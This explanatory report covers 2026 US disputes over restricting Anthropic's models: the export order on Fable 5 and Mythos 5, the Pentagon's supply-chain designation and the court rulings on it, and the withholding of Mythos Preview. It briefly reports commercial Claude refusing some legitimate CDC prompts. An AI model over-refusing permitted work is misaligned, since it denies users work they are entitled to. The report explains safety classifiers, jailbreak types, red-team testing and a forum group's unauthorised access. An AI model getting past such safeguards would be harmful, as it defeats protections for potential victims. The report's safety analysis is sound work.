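# Government Restriction of AI Models on National Security Grounds When the Developer Has Its Own Safety Measures

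## Safety filters, access limits and the government's powers

A government that considers an AI model dangerous to national security can try to limit who uses it. The companies that build the most capable models also set limits, by screening users' requests and choosing who gets access. During 2026, the US government and American developers disagreed, and sometimes negotiated, over how the two sets of limits should fit together.

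On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public with what it called its strongest safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. Three days later the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could access either model (the June order). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the department lifted the last of the controls on 30 June.

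The case raises the questions of whether a developer's safety filters should count for or against government limits on who may use a model, and who should decide when a model's capabilities affect national security. Both questions are hard to understand without knowing how filters affect a model and what powers a government has to restrict it.

### The layers of protection

Developers use several safeguards together. Anthropic calls its approach "defence in depth", meaning that it layers imperfect protections so that one catches what another misses. In a technical post about Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls.

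The developer first gives the model safety training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. This behavior becomes part of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

A safety filter (Anthropic's word is "classifier") is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. When a filter blocks something, the user gets a notice, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in under 5% of sessions.

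Filters make mistakes, so the developer has to decide which kind it prefers. Anthropic chose to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. These requests make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The filters may block a programmer's innocent debugging question. The developer can also move the boundary of what is blocked later, without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change after launch that made the biology filter trigger on far fewer harmless requests. Since a change in June, the cybersecurity filter has interrupted more routine coding.

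Monitoring detects misuse after it has happened. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. The company concedes that this policy puts it at some disadvantage with customers.

An access limit is a rule about who may use a model. Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted cyber defenders and operators of critical software. Access limits can also be combined with filters. At launch, Anthropic planned to let a small number of life scientists use Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters still on. Governments can also set access limits, as the June order did.

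### What a filter leaves in place

A filter sits between the user and the model and removes nothing from the model itself. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a clear example, because they share the same weights and Anthropic gave them different names only because their safeguards differ. *Behold Mythos!*, an outside account of the release from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also treats the two as identical except on subjects where Fable 5 withholds or weakens its answers.

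Mythos and Fable 5 still behave very differently. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit (working attack code) for an already public flaw in the core of Windows. In the company's tests, Fable 5's filters stopped the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. These are a developer's figures for its own product, but even if they are inaccurate, anyone who gets past the filters or obtains the version without them has the underlying ability.

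Developers often give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing a model with its safety filter on would mostly measure how well the filter works.

How well these protections can hold depends on where the model's weights are stored. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and people use the model over the internet. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can tighten a filter overnight, close an account or shut the model off. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June and had withdrawn both models within hours. The title of law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) refers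 to that effect.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy without the developer's filter. The developer cannot see what people ask the copy, and cannot cut off their access by closing an account. A government can forbid further distribution, but it cannot recall the copies that people already hold.

Hosting a model does not fully contain its abilities either. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distil Claude's abilities into competing models, whose makers could then release them without comparable safeguards. For this reason, Fable 5's filters block distillation as well as cyberattacks and biology.

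### Dual use, uplift and jailbreaks

Most of the disputes of 2026 centre on the ability of AI models to find flaws in software. This ability is dual use, because a defender can repair a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Both may give the model the same request, such as asking it to find what is wrong with a piece of code. A filter that blocked all flaw-finding would therefore take a valuable tool away from defenders.

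Anthropic's answer is to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
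| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

The high-risk row shows why developers want access limits as well as filters. A hired tester and a criminal may take the same steps to break into a bank's network. They differ in who they are and whether the bank agreed, but the text of a request seldom proves either. A filter can use only the text it processes, so it blocks the tester along with the criminal unless someone has vetted the tester beforehand.

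The table also distinguishes between cases of flaw-finding according to what other models can do. The test is uplift, meaning what a model lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Anthropic illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the uplift would have been serious. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same finding would provide no uplift today.

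Two parties can therefore agree on every detail of a demonstration and still disagree about the uplift because they use different baselines. A developer that measures against its competitors' public models will count as harmless anything those models can match, even if all of them together have made attacks easier than they were a year earlier. The definition is still the most workable one available, but it covers only the uplift from one more model, and a security official may be worried about the combined effect of all of them.

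A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, such as looking for a certain kind of flaw in a certain kind of code, and fails on everything else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, so an attacker could use the same trick to get the model to find a flaw, write the exploit and help them move through the victim's network. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which get past the filter but reach only into the safety margin, where the requests were probably harmless. On this view, a wide margin also acts as a buffer that an attacker must cross before reaching anything dangerous.

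Nobody claims to have an unbeatable filter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the June order, Anthropic said it aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to catch those that succeed. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding weaknesses, without producing a universal jailbreak. This is decent evidence, but it comes from the developer, which acknowledged in the same announcement that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. A motivated state could also spend far more than 1,000 hours.

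Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a severity scale to make such findings comparable. It scores a jailbreak on uplift, how many different attacks it enables, how much work it takes to use and how easily an attacker could learn of it, then converts the scores into five levels. A jailbreak with no uplift is placed at the lowest level regardless of its other scores, so the scale reflects Anthropic's view of what matters. In July 2026 the scale was still a draft, and no government had adopted it.

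### What the government can do, and through whom

A US government that wants to restrict a model has four main means.

- An export licence requirement reaches foreigners, since it obliges a company to get permission before it sends a controlled item abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States.
- Exclusion from government purchasing reaches the government's own use of a product and leaves the developer free to sell to the public.
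- A request to delay or stagger a release reaches as far as the developer agrees to go, because it has no legal force of its own.
- A statute reaches whatever the legislature writes into it, including use by Americans at home.

The Trump administration has used the first three. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the government used its models, imposed the June order, and reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. States have acted before Congress on the fourth. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, while a federal proposal to temporarily override some state AI laws was still a discussion draft in June.

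Some of these means are much faster than others. The Commerce Department imposed the June order without a public rule or comment period, through an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covers any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not restrict American users, but they lost access too because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that it is unsettled whether a model "exports" anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt.

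The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, administers these letters. Its work on AI has mostly concerned chips. BIS added model weights to its list of controlled items in January 2025, under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS formally withdrew the rule, along with the control on weights, in a regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new regulation covers remote use of advanced chips and includes no general control on models.

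CAISI tests models and has no licensing role. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works through voluntary agreements with developers, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows its new name, adopted because a presidential order of September 2026 told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which shows the limits of all four means. The Chinese company Z.ai published the model's weights on 16 June 2026, four days after the June order, and the American government could not have withdrawn them by sending a letter.

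The Office of the National Cyber Director is the White House office that advises the president on cybersecurity. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide, in consultation with the director, which models count as "covered frontier models". The order sets up a voluntary review, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* cites a clause that rules out reading the order as a mandatory licensing scheme.

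UK AISI is a British government body that tests frontier models and their safeguards. Its findings matter in the American dispute because few other organisations outside Anthropic and the US government have tested Fable 5's filters. It has no authority over American export licences.

### The two roles of a filter

People who argue about safety filters often talk past each other because a filter plays two roles at once.

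A strict safety filter is evidence of what the developer thinks of the underlying model, since companies don't annoy paying customers without a reason. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, accepted a wide safety margin, and wrote in its announcement that without safeguards Fable 5's capabilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". An official who reads this learns that the developer, which knows the model best, considers it hazardous without filters.

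A filter also reduces the danger. To the extent that it works, members of the public who use Fable 5 do not get the abilities that made the filter necessary.

Both statements can be true because the evidence concerns the weights on Anthropic's servers, while the reduction concerns the product that reaches the user. A stronger filter tends to strengthen the evidence and increase the reduction. The Commerce Department's conduct in June does not clearly match either statement. Its letter of 12 June covered Fable 5 with its filters and Mythos 5 without them on the same terms. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the stated reason was fear that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Two weeks later the department allowed the release of Mythos 5 to named organisations. Axios'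 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had by then found "appropriate safeguards" in place. Anthropic offers those organisations Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters, so the safeguards that satisfied him were presumably limits on who could use the model.

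## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic over its limits on use

Fifteen weeks before the June order, the Trump administration acted against Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to CGTN (2026), no American company had publicly received that designation before.

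### The terms in dispute

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had dedicated versions called Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than the public one. This policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited the two disputed uses. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

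Anthropic's limits on use were terms in a contract, and no safety filter enforced them. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic might therefore never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the terms.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier, instructing his department to put an "any lawful use" term into any contract for AI services.

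Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but he gave it until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law under which the government could compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

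At 3:47 pm on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department in a post to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic received the formal designation, dated 3 March, on 4 March.

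These measures differed in reach. Hegseth's post would have stopped defence contractors from using Claude even in work unrelated to the military, though the government later conceded that he had no legal authority to restrict that work. The formal designation excludes Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but Anthropic can still sell to contractors for their other business. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

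Contractors still have trouble telling what the ban covers. The purchasing rule that applies it bars them from using Claude "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it is unclear whether this includes a payroll or accounting tool that runs on Claude, and some contractors are likely to drop Anthropic's products entirely because they cannot be sure.

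### The government's argument

The government's first argument concerns who has authority over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company. Anthropic did not dispute the principle, and Amodei accepted in his statement of 26 February that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

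A company that declines to supply a product for some purpose does not overrule the customer if the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. The argument that a company is overruling the military is stronger once the military depends on its product. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a similar argument in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

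The best evidence for the "veto" charge is a meeting on 4 December 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, declared that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin read this as an offer to relax the policy. Anthropic probably meant it that way, but a commander who has to phone a supplier for permission still depends on the supplier's judgement. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the uses Anthropic restricts. The dispute therefore seems to have been about who would judge borderline cases rather than about any particular operation.

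The government also argued that a supplier with such views is itself a danger. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. This claim did badly in court, where Anthropic gave Judge Lin evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government did not rebut that evidence. A deployed model does not change, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers must test any new version before it is used.

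By 24 March Michael had dropped the claim about interference during an operation and was writing only about the risk in model updates. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

A more modest version of the worry has some merit, because a customer cannot simply delete a model's safety training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested malice. Still, a restriction written for the public can obstruct a government user with a legitimate task. Testing before deployment should catch the obvious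 refusals, though probably not all of the rare ones.

### The company's argument

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the two uses. In emails to Michael between December and March, Amodei wrote that Claude could not conduct autonomous warfare dependably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also warned that Claude, if used for surveillance, could collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

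Anthropic is well placed to know how its model fails, and Hegseth did not contradict Amodei on this point. But the Pentagon also tests models and could judge for itself whether Claude is fit for a given weapon. A limit based on reliability should end when the model improves. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that some uses undermine democratic values. Improving the model would not resolve this objection, because a more accurate model would make the problem worse. The objection is about what the law should allow, and a company has no special authority on that question, although it is entitled to its opinion and to choose what it sells.

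The company also argued that a customer who is free to decline a product may not punish the seller. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at a court hearing in May that the government could just not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs.

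The government's conduct gives this argument a good deal of support. In a single meeting, Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a threat to it. On 4 March, two days after writing that the company was an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said "I think we are very close here". Agencies later sought access to Mythos, Anthropic's next model.

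Simply not buying Claude would still have let contractors build it into products they sold to the Pentagon, as the government pointed out in court. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this risk in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

The punishment also harmed Anthropic beyond the lost sales. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic made that estimate as a litigant, and an injunction stopped most of the measures before anyone could check it.

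### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws at once, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a separate court on 9 March. The laws look alike, but differences in how they define a supply-chain risk turned out to matter.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
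| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Latest ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March. A judge can grant such an order before trial to a party likely to win. The injunction suspended Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the designation under section 3252, but it did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

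On 8 April a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. It did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but it agreed to hear the case quickly. The ruling left this designation in force while the other was suspended.

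In her final judgment on 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied mainly on the government's own words. Hegseth had denounced the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. She also found that the government had violated due process by giving the company no notice and no chance to respond.

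Lin held that the designation also failed under section 3252, because Congress had aimed the law at covert acts and hacking, not open disagreements over contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He gave Congress no discussion of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the department's rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael's memo was ready one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation, which Lin took as a sign of pretext. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action.

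The D.C. Circuit decided the other case for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training restrictions into Claude, as Anthropic does, counts as "manipulating" the product under section 4713. Anthropic had argued that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", implied a hostile motive, but Katsas disagreed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

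The majority also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available. In its view, Hegseth could exclude Anthropic outright rather than slowly review every system that used Claude, and cancelling the contracts for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. It rejected the due process claim because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. The department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of that advocacy.

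Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts, like the words around it, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor that honestly enforced a restriction the government disliked. National Law Review raises a similar concern, that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying, or to send updates, might also meet the majority's definition.

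The two courts can both be right about the statutes. An open refusal may not be subversion by an adversary but may still be manipulation by "any person", and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions on her statute. Their findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile, because they disagreed about what caused the punishment in the same dispute. The D.C. Circuit is right that the contract dispute came first and that the Pentagon had long tolerated Anthropic's views. But those facts explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude better than they explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from dealing with the company at all. Lin's account fits the evidence on those wider measures better.

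On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, no decision had been reported, and the section 4713 exclusion remained in force.

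### The contract term and the objection behind it

The litigation has not overturned Hegseth's "any lawful use" term. Anthropic's California lawsuit challenged the punishment for refusing the term but not the January memo, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. The D.C. Circuit's ruling strengthens the term because a company that refuses it now risks being excluded from other contractors' Pentagon work as well as losing its own contract.

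OpenAI, a competitor, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. If the report is accurate, the Pentagon would accept some safeguards from a supplier, as long as the supplier did not reserve the right to forbid a lawful use.

The two sides' accounts of the dispute have since diverged further. In a 20 November interview quoted by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The undisputed facts in Lin's order include only the two limits, and Freedom Bunker is a partisan outlet, so Michael's broader description needs better evidence.

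In June the Commerce Department was worried about who else might use Anthropic's models. In the Pentagon dispute the government was the user, and it objected that the safeguards were too strong. A better safety filter would not have answered that complaint, and under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning it could even have hurt Anthropic, because the more firmly a company builds a restriction into its product, the easier it is to show that the company has "manipulated" the product.

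## Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview

On 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April, the company announced that it would not offer the model to the public, a decision no government had ordered. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software.

Mythos Preview is a different model from Mythos 5, which the June order covered. Press accounts often call both models "Mythos" and can confuse them. For example, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes Fable 5 as a more heavily guarded version of the model that Anthropic had shown to selected users earlier in the year, but Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview on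 cyber tests, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

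An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Mythos Preview improved more on earlier models at this step. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had exploited flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the new model's abilities and risks, Mythos Preview did so reliably, though in a test without some of the browser's usual defences.

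Anthropic also had no safety filter it trusted to contain these abilities, and it planned to test new filters on a less dangerous model first. It relied on limited access for its partners, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Classifiers monitored how partners used Mythos Preview but blocked nothing, because defenders needed to do much of what a filter would stop.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misbehaviour by the model and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Withholding the model was therefore a separate decision, which Anthropic could reverse without breaking its own rules.

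Critics suspected a commercial motive. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) notes accusations that Anthropic was exaggerating the power of a technology it sells, while competing closely with OpenAI. Calling a product too dangerous to release attracts attention, but Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model and promised partners up to $100 million in free use. Whether its claim about the model was true matters more than its motives, and outsiders could test that claim.

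### What the British tests found

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a human would need about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

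UK AISI reported on 30 April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that GPT-5.5 was already on general release. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

The UK AI Security Institute then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports a wider gap. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems that no model had completed before.

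| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version (April) | 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| GPT-5.5 (April, then May) | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

According to Epoch AI, much of the confusion over whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally capable arose because early comparisons used a version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had given its partners a stronger one. With only ten attempts, a result of six against three could also easily be luck.

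Epoch AI therefore combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It estimated that the partners' version was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws is less clear. Glasswing partners recorded far more flaws than usual in April and May, but they also spent far more on the search. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic cited in advertising Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

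Mythos Preview was thus ahead of its competitors, especially at writing exploits, but within about three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, a model that anyone could buy had finished the same simulated attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports UK AISI's view that such abilities increasingly emerge from general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, other developers will reach the same level without aiming for it. In June, Anthropic itself predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

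The simulation was easier than a real attack in important ways. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked common defensive tools, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model may also be more capable than the tests showed, since it was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

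### Who got access and who did not

The launch announcement named eleven partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic was looking for organisations whose code many people depend on. When it expanded the programme in June, it estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

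That expansion increased the number of organisations from about 50 to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 150 new organisations were based in more than 15 countries and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before gaining access. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries added. In October Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into one tier of a broader programme that security teams can apply to join.

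The first selection left large gaps. All eleven named partners were American. Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare and communications were not well represented until June, eight weeks after the launch. Security companies outside the programme had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were members. Even after the expansion, the programme's 200 organisations were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic expected to need such tools.

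Anthropic's best defence of its choice is that fixing widely used software also protects people who never get the model. A hospital outside the programme benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, if it installs the update, but it gets no such help with software written only for its own use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the groups that joined in June, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it chose well. Government officials faced the same problem when they later began to influence who received new models.

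The programme found flaws much faster than people could fix them. In a 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, and they had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. The number of patches was low partly because the reports were recent, but a head start helps defenders little if they cannot fix the flaws in that time.

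*Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson) reports that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, despite the access limit. Anthropic said it was investigating.

### The government's reaction

Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch, according to a source cited in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. They wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos Preview and similar models, and to prepare their defences. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. None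 of those banks was among the named Glasswing partners.

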